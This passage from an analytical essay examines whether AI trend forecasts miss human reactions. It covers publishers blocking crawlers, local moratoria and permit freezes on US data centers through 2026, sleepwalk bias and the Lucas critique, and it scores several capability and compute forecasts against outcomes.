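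Blocking can also favor large AI companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found news sites that refused every popular AI crawler except the one whose owner had a licensing deal. They also found that 9.5% of the million most popular sites refused Common Crawl, nearly as many as refused GPTBot. OpenAI can buy access or generate synthetic replacements, but university researchers and volunteer groups like EleutherAI depend on Common Crawl's free archive. As a result, a publisher trying to refuse a large company often refuses its smallest competitors too.

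Some factors work against this. Lawyers prefer to sue companies with money, so a small developer that trains on Common Crawl may never hear from a publisher. A license that charges by use, like Yahoo's, lets a newcomer pay little at first. A broad win for OpenAI in New York would bring the cost of licensing lawfully obtained text for training close to zero, at least in that court, and leave publishers mainly with fresh news to sell. If OpenAI lost, the largest firms would have to pay first, though they can also best afford it.

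Current evidence suggests that the response of publishers and artists is a diverting reaction. It changed where developers get their text and what they pay for it, and it probably favored companies with large budgets, but the capabilities of the leading models kept growing at much the same pace. So far, a forecaster extending a capability trend could have ignored the response with little loss of accuracy, but one predicting how many firms would train their own models would have needed to account for it.

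## Data center construction and local opposition

Developers have to build each data center in a particular place, where neighbors can object and local officials decide whether to allow it. They are building in more places every year. A map in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) shows 720 American sites, 181 under construction and the rest planned. *America's Next Great Buildout* (Barber, 2026) cites an estimate by the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that investment in data centers, power systems and computing equipment could reach $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, or about 3.6% of US output each year. Another version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper puts the total nearer $9 trillion.

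### Local costs and distant users

A data center that runs a chatbot serves users all over the world, but its burdens fall mostly on its neighbors. A large campus takes up land, uses water for cooling and makes noise. The county gains property taxes and construction work, but few permanent jobs. Opponents most often cite utility bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*.

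Higher electricity bills affect the most people. When a utility builds power lines and substations for a new campus, regulators may let it recover the cost from all its customers. If it spends $300 million and has a million customers, each pays $300 over the life of the equipment, before interest. The developer can prevent this by paying for the equipment, and a campus that also helps pay for the existing grid can lower other customers' bills. But if the developer abandons the project after the utility has built the lines, the other customers may have to pay for them. Residents cannot easily tell in advance which will happen. Fortune (2026) quotes one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, complaining that the cost of improvements "doesn't go to the developer."

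In a Heatmap poll, more than half of respondents held data centers largely responsible for rising electricity prices. More than seven in ten opposed new ones near their homes, up from just over four in ten the previous fall.

Opposition grew with the number of projects. Data Center Watch counted 142 groups in 24 states in its first report, 396 groups at the end of 2025, and 833 in 49 states three months later. By the end of June 2026 it had found only ten more, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). But by then local officials were acting on opponents' complaints.

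### Where officials can stop a project

Local disputes over data centers usually start with zoning, the rules that determine what an owner may build on each piece of land. Where a county allows data centers "by right," a developer needs only routine approvals. Elsewhere, elected officials must vote on the project, usually after a public hearing, so opponents often try to abolish by-right construction. Prince William County, Virginia, moved to do so in September 2026, and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban on data centers, according to Urbano (2026) in *Data Centers*. In July 2026, the developer QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre project near the Manassas battlefield after protests and legal challenges, S&P Global reported.

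A local government can also impose a moratorium, a temporary pause on applications or approvals, while it writes permanent rules. Many moratoriums apply only to large projects. According to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, Sarasota County, Florida, stopped projects of 50 megawatts (MW) or more until at least July 2027, and Minneapolis paused facilities larger than 350,000 square feet for six months. Megawatts measure how much power a site can draw, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

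Grid connection is a separate hurdle, because the utility or grid operator must decide whether it can supply the site. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), says that connection now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. In April, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Most of those projects will never be built. Texas now requires applicants to prove that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, which has slowed speculative requests. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the queue, which added months of delay.

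States also require an air permit for a campus that generates its own power, and may require another permit for one that discharges water. On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused environmental permits for projects of 50 MW and above for up to a year, making New York the first state to halt large data centers. SemiAnalysis estimates that the order has delayed nearly 1 GW. The legislature had passed its own bill on June 4, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Texas froze its environmental permits for data centers on September 21, and Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits on October 9.

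Legislatures have been more cautious. By July, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay data centers. Six had failed, and Maine's governor had vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that governors and legislators were still hesitant in August to follow New York, although most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. State lawmakers did pass other rules. ION Analytics (2026) counted 30 new laws in 16 states by mid-June. Energy and water costs and tax incentives were leading subjects of debate that year.

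### Counts of blocked projects

The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. The project tracks local opposition and sells detailed reports about it.

| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed |
|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | $64 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $130 billion (75 projects) |
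| Second quarter of 2026 | $68 billion (45 projects) |

These totals do not rise steadily. One quarter accounted for most of the 2025 figure, and the value halved between the first and second quarters of 2026. A few very large projects can greatly change the total. Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico for the cloud company Oracle, has an announced cost of $165 billion, more than all 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026 combined.

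"Blocked or delayed" also combines two different outcomes. Data Center Watch separated them in its first report, which listed $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. If the blocked share, 28%, also applied to the first quarter of 2026, about $37 billion of the $130 billion would have been blocked. Even that would overstate the lost capacity, because a developer whose proposal fails in one county may build in another, and some projects had no realistic chance of completion. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that opponents often defeat a rezoning proposal that exists only on paper but rarely slow a project that already has money and equipment.

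Data Center Watch's count also misses some losses. It cannot easily include the many proposals that developers withdraw quietly, or the projects they never propose because they expect opposition.

### Counts of moratoria

Michael Bommarito, a legal technology researcher affiliated with Stanford, keeps an open inventory of local moratoria. Davis and Olson's chart of his data shows 173 new data center moratoria in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. In April, Bommarito (2026) warned in *Moratorium Nation* that the subject was changing almost weekly. Other counts support the general picture. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that a Georgia Tech tracker found almost 40 local governments in Georgia had approved some form of moratorium. LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) reports that California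 officials had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June.

The number of moratoria is a poor measure of how much construction they stop. Most last six to 12 months. Of the 222 moratoria listed in the April edition of *Moratorium Nation*, 50 had already expired or been replaced or withdrawn, and some applied to batteries, solar farms, wind turbines or cryptocurrency mining. The count also gives a rural county with no proposals the same weight as a county with many. Four Indiana counties that Knuhtsen and colleagues checked had no data centers when they adopted moratoria, and Maine had less than 5 MW planned when its ban reached the governor.

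Officials increasingly impose moratoria before any developer applies, as Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes. These moratoria delay no projects at first, but each one leaves developers with fewer places to build when another county rejects their projects.

### Construction so far

In October 2026, with more than 300 local moratoria adopted, SemiAnalysis forecast that developers would add more than 50 GW of capacity worldwide in 2027 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026, *Datacenters 2027*). Davis and Olson presented this number in a passage about American construction, but SemiAnalysis expected about 38 GW for the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

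More than 24 GW of the worldwide total was in advanced construction, and customers had signed almost $1 trillion in binding leases during the year. In the 20 American states with the most capacity due in 2027, builders had already started on about three-quarters of that capacity.

SemiAnalysis also checked the moratoria project by project. In September it found about 20 GW of planned capacity in places with local restrictions and expected delays to 1.5 GW. By mid-October it had raised these to 21 GW and 2.3 GW, with the delays concentrated in three projects. Neither estimate included the Texas permit freeze. Some projects already had legal protection, and others did not need the affected approval until after the moratorium ended. The delayed capacity was about 11% of the capacity in restricted areas and equal to about 6% of what SemiAnalysis expected nationwide in 2027.

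SemiAnalysis sells its construction forecasts to investors and technology companies, and its 2027 figure may prove too high. At a time when SemiAnalysis was forecasting 43 GW, the investor Brad Gerstner thought only about 25 GW would get built. But SemiAnalysis bases its number on satellite images and building records, while Gerstner described his as a hunch.

### Shortages and other causes of delay

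A shortage of electrical transformers is a bottleneck rather than a reaction. Opposition and shortages often affect the same project, so a forecaster needs to know which one determines its opening date:

delay caused by opposition = opening date with the restriction − opening date without it

Suppose a moratorium moves a project's permit from January 2027 to January 2028, and the builders need six months after they have both the permit and the transformers. If the transformers arrive in March 2028, the project opens in September 2028 with or without the moratorium, so the opposition causes no delay. If they arrive in June 2027, the moratorium moves the opening from December 2027 to July 2028, a delay of seven months.

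Transformer shortages are severe, and several major manufacturers have sold their main products three to four years ahead. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) quotes an executive at the developer Crusoe, who told Bloomberg that transformers, circuit breakers and batteries make up less than 10% of a data center's cost but that no site can open without them. Buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the queue, which favors companies with plenty of capital. If opponents kill a project that has ordered equipment, the manufacturer can offer its place to the next buyer, so part of the lost capacity reappears elsewhere.

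In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the 16 GW of data center capacity planned for the year would arrive late because of power limits, grid equipment shortages and local opposition, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). News outlets later turned this estimate into a claim that half of American data centers faced delay or cancellation. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reported that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most of these projects were speculative and never likely to open in 2026. Over six months, they changed their own 2026 forecast for the largest technology companies' North American sites by only about 1%.

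Some data center delays have causes other than local opposition. At a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, the developer planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, but late deliveries and slow installation of cooling and electrical systems stretched that to 10 or 11 months.

The causes of delay at Project Jupiter are harder to separate. Oracle planned to power the campus with two groups of gas turbines. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year faces a stricter federal review, and the applications requested limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State regulators found that the turbines could emit far more, and in March 2026 they postponed a decision and ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. Oracle withdrew the applications in April and proposed cleaner fuel cells. These still needed gas, and the state land office had refused to let the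 pipeline cross its land. In May federal regulators began a full review of the route, and SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. Opponents slowed several steps, but the campus might well have been late without them, because its design depended on a new pipeline and barely met the pollution limits.

Finance and chips may matter more over the next two years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. If so, a moratorium would reduce computing power by less than the gigawatts it delays could support, because developers would lack the chips to fill some of the buildings.

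### How developers respond

Developers often withdraw a proposal before officials vote on it, because a public rejection would give opponents elsewhere a precedent to cite. They then look for a friendlier county, submit a different design or choose industrial land that needs fewer approvals. Large companies buy land in several places ahead of time, so losing one site need not stop a project. When a developer successfully moves a project, local opposition changes where computing capacity is built but has little effect on the total, so it is a diverting reaction.

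Companies can also pay for some of a data center's local costs. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. Meta agreed to pay for a dedicated power plant that the utility Entergy will build. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that developers have begun to offer credits on household electricity bills, and that Amazon and Google have started to drop the confidentiality agreements that kept residents from learning about projects. Such payments make a data center more expensive, but they address the complaint about who pays, which better cooling cannot do.

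Some companies generate their own power with gas turbines or fuel cells. This avoids the wait for a grid connection and may spare other customers the cost of new lines. But it requires air permits and can create new opponents, because neighbors may object to the power plant as well as to higher bills. Texas's September freeze blocked these permits, so companies that had turned to on-site power to avoid grid delays ran into a different obstacle.

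Companies have also begun suing local governments and have won some cases, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. A court victory can save a single project, but it may encourage voters to elect officials who will write stricter rules.

### The November elections and the 2028 pipeline

In June 2026, about 90% of those voting in Monterey Park, California, supported a ban on data centers. This was apparently the first such vote in the country, according to Route Fifty's *Data center moratoriums gain ground in states and cities* (2026). *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that dozens of communities voted on restrictions in November. By November 4, voters had decided 47 local measures that year, and 46 of the results favored tighter controls, according to Ballotpedia figures cited in *More cities move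 to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Such measures usually reach the ballot where people already feel strongly about a project, so the results probably overstate opposition nationwide.

Barkin and colleagues studied 20 nominees for governor in ten states with large construction plans and found that none supported unrestricted construction. Nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted conditions on new projects, with each group split about evenly by party. Conditions such as paying for grid upgrades make a data center more expensive, but a pause can stop a project that still needs a permit.

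Texas matters most because it accounts for nearly 30% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2028. Abbott, a Republican, extended his pause to environmental permits six weeks before the election (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stricter moratorium. Both candidates had taken a position against rapid construction, so his defeat does not show that voters punished him for allowing data centers.

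The state resumed issuing permits after the election (Foxhall, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*, 2026), ending a freeze of about eight weeks. By then ERCOT had completed its audit, and regulators soon approved a major permit for SpaceX (Focal News, *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause*, 2026). Hinojosa has pledged a new moratorium when she takes office in January, which leaves developers about two months to obtain permits. During the campaign, she said it would last until lawmakers gave communities a voice, protected household bills and ended tax incentives for data centers. The regular legislative session ends on May 31, 2027, and new laws might not take effect until late summer, so the pause could last four to eight months.

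Cities have also kept tightening their rules. On November 9 the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium until June 30, 2027, and Memphis is preparing permanent regulations. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium. Democrats will control both houses from January, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

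An index of chip company shares fell 12.2% on November 5 as investors reacted to the election, and UBS estimated that about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 was at risk of a pause, according to Sean's *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing* (2026). Goldman Sachs argued that restrictions on new permits do not stop projects already under way, according to MacroBusiness' *As the tide goes out, AI's been swimming naked* (2026). Both banks can be right, because builders have started on most of the capacity due in 2027 but little of the capacity due in 2028.

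SemiAnalysis expects American developers to add 62.2 GW in 2028, about 64% more than in 2027. If 30% of that slipped into later years, 2028 would still set a record at about 43.5 GW, but annual growth would fall to about 15%, a strong damping reaction. Because this slowdown would come about two years after the surge in moratoria, a forecaster who saw strong construction in 2027 could easily and wrongly conclude that local opposition had failed. How much the delayed capacity would slow AI itself depends on what laboratories would have done with the extra compute.

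## Whether trend forecasts systematically miss reactions

Few American towns had adopted moratoria on data centers by mid-2025, so a line fitted to construction up to then reflects almost no effect from them. Extending that line to 2028 assumes that councils, governors and voters will keep behaving as they did before most of them had noticed the industry. Critics of trend extrapolation think the method generally makes this mistake, treating people as passive while something that affects them keeps growing. If they are right, trend forecasts should mostly overestimate growth, and forecasters could correct for this in advance.

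### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) named the idea that forecasters underrate other people's responses. Schubert argues that forecasters too often expect people to walk into a disaster without trying to avoid it. Marx, for instance, expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental collapse and resource shortages, or feared that the Y2K bug would cripple computers that stored years as two digits. Schubert thinks disaster was possible in most or all of these cases and that determined effort prevented it.

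Schubert suggests two reasons why forecasts might miss reactions. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. People also mix up predictions and warnings. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, so anyone who reads it as a prediction will find it too pessimistic. Only the first reason applies to most AI trend forecasts, since an estimate of chip sales, for example, is not a warning. Many people also want AI to grow, whereas almost nobody wanted the Y2K bug to strike.

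Some readers countered with disasters that people failed to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War, and the *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet its crew did not fill the lifeboats. One reader added the 2008 financial crisis, which caught traders who trusted the authorities to prevent recessions. Schubert replied that his claim was about averages, and that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster but less often than forecasters expect. Another reader pointed out that settling the question would take a representative sample of predictions, which would be hard to collect.

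Scoring even a single prediction can be difficult. One reader cited Thomas Malthus's famous prediction that population growth would outrun the food supply. Another objected that Malthus had predicted this only if population grew without limit, which it has not.

In a later addition, Schubert listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The danger may arrive too fast, be hard to observe or seem less urgent than other problems. Conflict or free-riding may prevent cooperation, or the problem may prove harder to solve than expected. Schubert guesses that forecasters do not distinguish enough between situations that meet these conditions and those that do not.

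The AI disputes fit this list fairly well. A data center takes more than a year to build, stands near the people it bothers and often needs permission from a council that can refuse on its own. Scraping was hard to see until chatbots appeared, and a publisher that blocks crawlers may lose visibility while the model trains on everyone else's pages. Local officials have delayed some large projects, while publishers have hardly slowed the leading models. But such a fit is easy to find afterward, and a better test would be whether the list can predict the outcome of a dispute that has not yet happened.

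### The Lucas critique

Economists have a more precise version of the charge. By the 1970s they were using large statistical models to compare policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), summarized how these models worked in one equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) stands for outside forces such as tax rates, ε(t) is chance, and θ is a set of fixed numbers that describe how people behave, such as the share of extra income they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, replaced x with a proposed policy and calculated the result. Lucas objected that θ would not stay fixed, because people decide what to spend and invest partly by guessing what will happen next, and a new policy changes their guesses.

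His first example was household spending. Suppose families spend 90 cents of every dollar they expect to keep receiving, and that in the past only a third of each increase in income has lasted. Families who have learned this will spend about 30 cents of each extra dollar. An economist who applies that figure to a permanent tax cut of $1,000 a year will predict $300 of new spending, but families who understand the cut is permanent will spend $900.

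Lucas's main target was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation was high. The models implied that a government could keep unemployment low permanently by accepting permanent inflation. But once workers and firms expect inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears.

The same problem arises with AI policy. An estimate of how many advanced chips Chinese laboratories could use in 2025 reflected their ability to rent chips legally abroad, so it would be of little use for 2027, after the United States restricted rental. A plain trend line is even less suited to such questions than the models Lucas criticized, because it has no term for policy and so cannot show what a state moratorium would do.

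Lucas praised the short-term record of the economists' models, which he attributed partly to forecasters who kept refitting their equations and adjusting for recent errors. People's behavior usually changed slowly, so frequent refitting could keep up with it. But he warned that over longer periods, ignoring the causes of the drift would bring "large, unpredictable errors." If Schubert is right, a forecaster can do better on average by lowering every alarming forecast a little, but Lucas gives no reason to expect the errors to be mostly in one direction.

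### The case for extending the line

A fitted growth rate already reflects the effect of past opposition, so opposition makes a forecast wrong only when it becomes stronger or weaker. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, and new opposition will cut its growth to 60% a year after the first year. A forecast that assumes continued doubling is exactly right at the end of the first year. After three years it predicts an eightfold increase, but the actual increase is 2 × 1.6 × 1.6, or about 5.1-fold, so the forecast is 56% too high.

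Defenders can also point to Epoch AI's observation that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown at a fairly constant rate since 2010, and that the trend up to 2020 would have predicted the largest run of 2024 reasonably well. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, did not break the trend when it appeared in 2017. But for most of that time AI provoked little organized opposition. Chip controls, mass blocking of crawlers and local moratoria all came in the last four or five years of a 16-year series, so the record mostly shows that the trend survived changes in technology.

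Developers may also find ways around obstacles to growth. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to need about 10 gigawatts by 2030 if trends continue, more than almost any single power plant can generate. Developers have begun to divide training among several data centers, which lets them draw power in several places. Human-written text may run short too, but reinforcement learning needs little of it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek used only tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems to train R1 to reason, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while working on them.

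*Generalizing from One Trend*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a famous forecast that failed because it ignored such responses. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich looked at world population growth and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Population did keep growing, but farmers increased their harvests more than he had allowed for, and the average person's diet improved. Extrapolating past harvests as well would have captured some of that response.

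The essay's readers disagreed about how much blame extrapolation deserves. One recalled psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that simple projections of political and economic trends did better than pundits. Another discussed *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book, published shortly before the market crashed, which predicted that American share prices would soar. This reader thought the number was a reasonable guess stated with too much confidence. The Dow Jones index first passed 36,000 in November 2021.

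### What forecasters assume about opposition

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch AI published in September 2025, does consider how the trends might break. It names three kinds of cause as the most credible:

- changes in how society coordinates AI development, such as a shift in investor sentiment or tight regulation
- shortages of chips, energy or other supplies
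- changes in how AI development works, such as AI automating much of the research

Epoch AI gives no probability for any of these in its summary, its chapters on scaling or its conclusion. It calls continued growth "likely" or "fairly likely," which a reader could take to mean anything from 60% to 90%.

Epoch AI pays more attention to investor sentiment than to regulation. Its discussion of investment mentions regulation, recession and war as outside events that could disrupt the trend, then sets all three aside and considers what would happen if progress stalled and companies shifted their spending from training to cheaper uses. In its conclusion, Epoch AI says that rules on power and infrastructure could affect where large-scale training happens and how easily, but takes no position on what the rules should be.

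The charts that project benchmark scores include 90% prediction bands. These reflect the scatter of past scores around a fitted curve and the uncertainty of the fit, and Epoch AI warns that the full uncertainty is larger. The bands don't account for the chance of a new law, so they don't show how likely Epoch AI thought one was.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is the research organization RAND's review of forecasts of AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Its chapter on validation briefly discusses reflexivity, in which beliefs about a system's future alter that future, as one reason forecasts are hard to check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and can signal that regulation is urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment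 or make people complacent. They add that either kind may provoke regulation that changes the course of AI in unintended ways. They advise decision-makers to account for reflexivity, but offer no method for doing so and no estimate of its size.

Elsewhere in the review, Sarma and colleagues list organized opposition, including campaigns for a pause in frontier development, among the reasons AI might spread slowly through the economy even if its abilities improve quickly. Opposition does not appear among the main limitations in their table rating the signals that forecasters use. For example, they rate trends in compute as highly robust and give as the main limitation that compute alone does not guarantee capability.

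Both organizations know that people may push back, but neither quantifies the opposition. A forecast without such an estimate is hard to fault when opposition arrives, because its makers can say they mentioned the possibility.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Few forecasts relevant to these disputes are specific enough to check, and some have not yet come due. The table includes one projection made for this table, because dated, numerical forecasts of China's lag are hard to find.

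| Forecast | Date made | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training run of 2024 follows the trend as of 2020 | Calculated afterward | Close to the line | Small |
| The stock of AI chips grows 2.3-fold a year | September 2025 | 2.6-fold in a year, as estimated in November 2026 | Too low |
| The Epoch Capabilities Index reaches 168 in mid-November 2026 | September 2026 | 174 | Too low |
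| AI time horizons double every seven months | March 2025 | Every 3.6 months by November 2026 | Too low |
| China's best models stay 14 months behind | Constructed from May 2024 data | About four months behind in July 2026 | Too high |
| Developers use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032 | 2024 | Period has barely begun | Not settled |
| 30% to 50% of US data center capacity planned for 2026 opens late | February 2026 | No final count | Not settled |

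Capability forecasts are the easiest to score. Epoch AI fitted a line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on its index between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year, and its value for November 12, 2026 was 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, a score of 174, which was at the top of the interval and about six points above the line, or roughly five months ahead of the trend.

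Three months earlier the same line had looked too optimistic. In mid-August it had risen to 164.5, while the record was still 162.5, set by a model from June. Records arrive in jumps, so the best score usually falls behind a rising line between releases, and a short gap is weak evidence that opposition, or anything else, is slowing AI.

An older line would have done much worse. Before reasoning models appeared, the index was rising by about six points a year. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives about 146, which is 28 points too low. The error arose because developers had found a better way to train models, not because of opposition. The 14-point line is a refit made after the older one failed, much like the corrections Lucas saw economists making.

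The second measure of capability is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 METR put the longest time horizon at about an hour and the doubling time at about seven months. At that pace, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) instead found horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They used newer and harder tasks than METR had in 2025, so the horizons are not strictly comparable, but the difference is probably too large for the change in tasks to explain.

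Forecasters who adjusted for a slowdown have not done better so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the benchmark's 2026 update, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning had taken up a large share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured in November. The slowdown may still come in 2027. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher finds software forecasts made on January 14 much too conservative a month later.

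One likely reason for these errors is that AI developers also reacted to AI, by using it in their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this has sped up progress at one company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the central estimate: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to three times as fast. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

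If METR is right, trend forecasts missed a reaction that sped the trend up. Critics who say that extrapolation treats people as passive usually have opponents in mind, but it treats laboratories and investors the same way. They respond to better AI by spending more on it and using it to build the next model. This reaction is the third cause that Epoch AI listed in 2025, and so far the only one of the three that has visibly changed the capability trend.

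The chip forecast is a weaker test because the 2.3-fold figure matches a series for Nvidia's chips alone, while the 2.6-fold estimate covers all AI computing capacity.

The forecast about text has hardly been tested, but it is possible to calculate how much the publishers' resistance could affect it. Epoch AI estimates the stock of public human-written text at between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens and finds that training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year. The time it takes to use up a stock that is k times larger is:

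extra years = ln(k) ÷ ln(2.7)

For k = 10, the answer is 2.3 years, so uncertainty about the size of the stock alone moves the date by that much. Refusals have a much smaller effect. Removing 8% of the text, the share that one experiment lost by honoring every site's refusal of AI crawlers, would bring the date forward by only about a month. Even if publishers withheld half of all public text, the date would move by about eight months. Because demand nearly triples every year, only a very large cut in supply would change the date much. Epoch AI thinks that images, audio and video could expand the stock tenfold or more, although models may learn less from them.

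Data center capacity is the one case in which opponents might have cut the total, but it is too early to check any of the forecasts that would show this. Sightline Climate's February estimate combined delays from several causes, so a final count for 2026 will not isolate the effect of opposition. SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2028 is the better test because builders still need many of the permits for that capacity.

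### Total pace, and who leads, at what price and under what rules

The forecast of China's lag is about who leads, not how fast AI improves overall. The lag is the time between a Chinese model's release and the release of the first American model that scored at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 was almost 14 months behind GPT-4. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about four months behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Someone who expected chip controls to keep the lag at its 2024 level would have overestimated the 2026 lag by more than nine months.

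Extending the trend in the lag would have been even worse. By the same method, DeepSeek's R1 was about a month behind OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, so a line through V2 and R1 would have put China in the lead in February. Ten months after R1, Kimi K2 Thinking was almost seven months behind. The R1 figure is sensitive to the version of the scores used, since Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on an older version, found no gap shorter than four months. The lag swings widely under either version, and because it depends on a few companies' release dates, a straight line is a poor way to forecast it.

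The controls may not have caused the narrowing, but a forecaster who assumed they would only slow Chinese progress would have missed the laboratories' response to scarcity.

It makes sense that reactions would upset forecasts of who leads more than forecasts of the total. Suppose ten counties each host a tenth of a company's construction and one of them bans data centers. If the other nine take the displaced projects, the forecast of the total is still right, but the forecast for the county with the ban is completely wrong. The same holds when one laboratory loses access to chips or one publisher withdraws its archive. The total holds up as long as others can make up the difference. Texas worries investors more than a rural county does because few other places could absorb its share of the capacity due in 2028.

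The same quantity can be a total for one forecaster and a share for another. American data center capacity is a total for a chip company that cannot sell as many processors elsewhere. For someone forecasting the world's computing capacity, it is one country's share, and other countries might build what America does not.

Prices also respond to reactions, though there is little evidence for scoring price forecasts. Before 2023, most developers paid nothing for the web text they copied, and a forecaster who assumed it would stay free would have missed both the licensing deals and Anthropic's settlement. Such changes affect forecasts of AI companies' costs long before they affect forecasts of capability.

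Rules are the hardest to extrapolate, because they stay the same for years and then change on a single day. The American government's advice that renting out computing power was not an export stood for almost 18 years. Anyone who predicted each year that it would continue would have been wrong only once, in the year that mattered most to Moonshot. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that a method can forecast rules. Forecasters need to recognize when a change has become likely, and a trend line does not help with that.

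Forecasts of total pace are not necessarily more accurate. The six-point line missed the index by 28 points, or two years of progress at the newer rate. Total pace has surprised forecasters mainly because of inventions and investment, while the actions of opponents and rivals have also led to surprises about who leads, at what price and under what rules.

### How the cases were chosen

Only three forecasts in the table were published in advance and have a result, which is a very small sample. All three were too low. If errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, three would all fall on the same side one time in four. Six errors would all fall on the same side only one time in 32, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. These three errors are not independent, because Kinniment and colleagues and Epoch AI tested many of the same models, and more chips help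 produce better models.

The timing of these tests favors extrapolation. The index forecast covered only the two months after publication, and the time-horizon forecast covered 20 months. Data center moratoria would mostly affect buildings due in 2028, so a test that ends in November 2026 will almost inevitably show little effect on AI.

The choice of disputes favors the critics. Chip controls, open-weight models, blocked crawlers and data center moratoria are well known because someone reacted strongly. Many AI developments provoked little resistance, and some campaigns failed. In March 2023, an open letter signed by many prominent researchers asked laboratories to pause the training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory announced such a pause in response. A forecaster who had lowered a forecast of the trend because of that letter would have been wrong, and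 a study of well-known reactions would leave out that mistake. Ehrlich's prediction and *Dow 36,000* have the opposite problem, because people remember them for failing.

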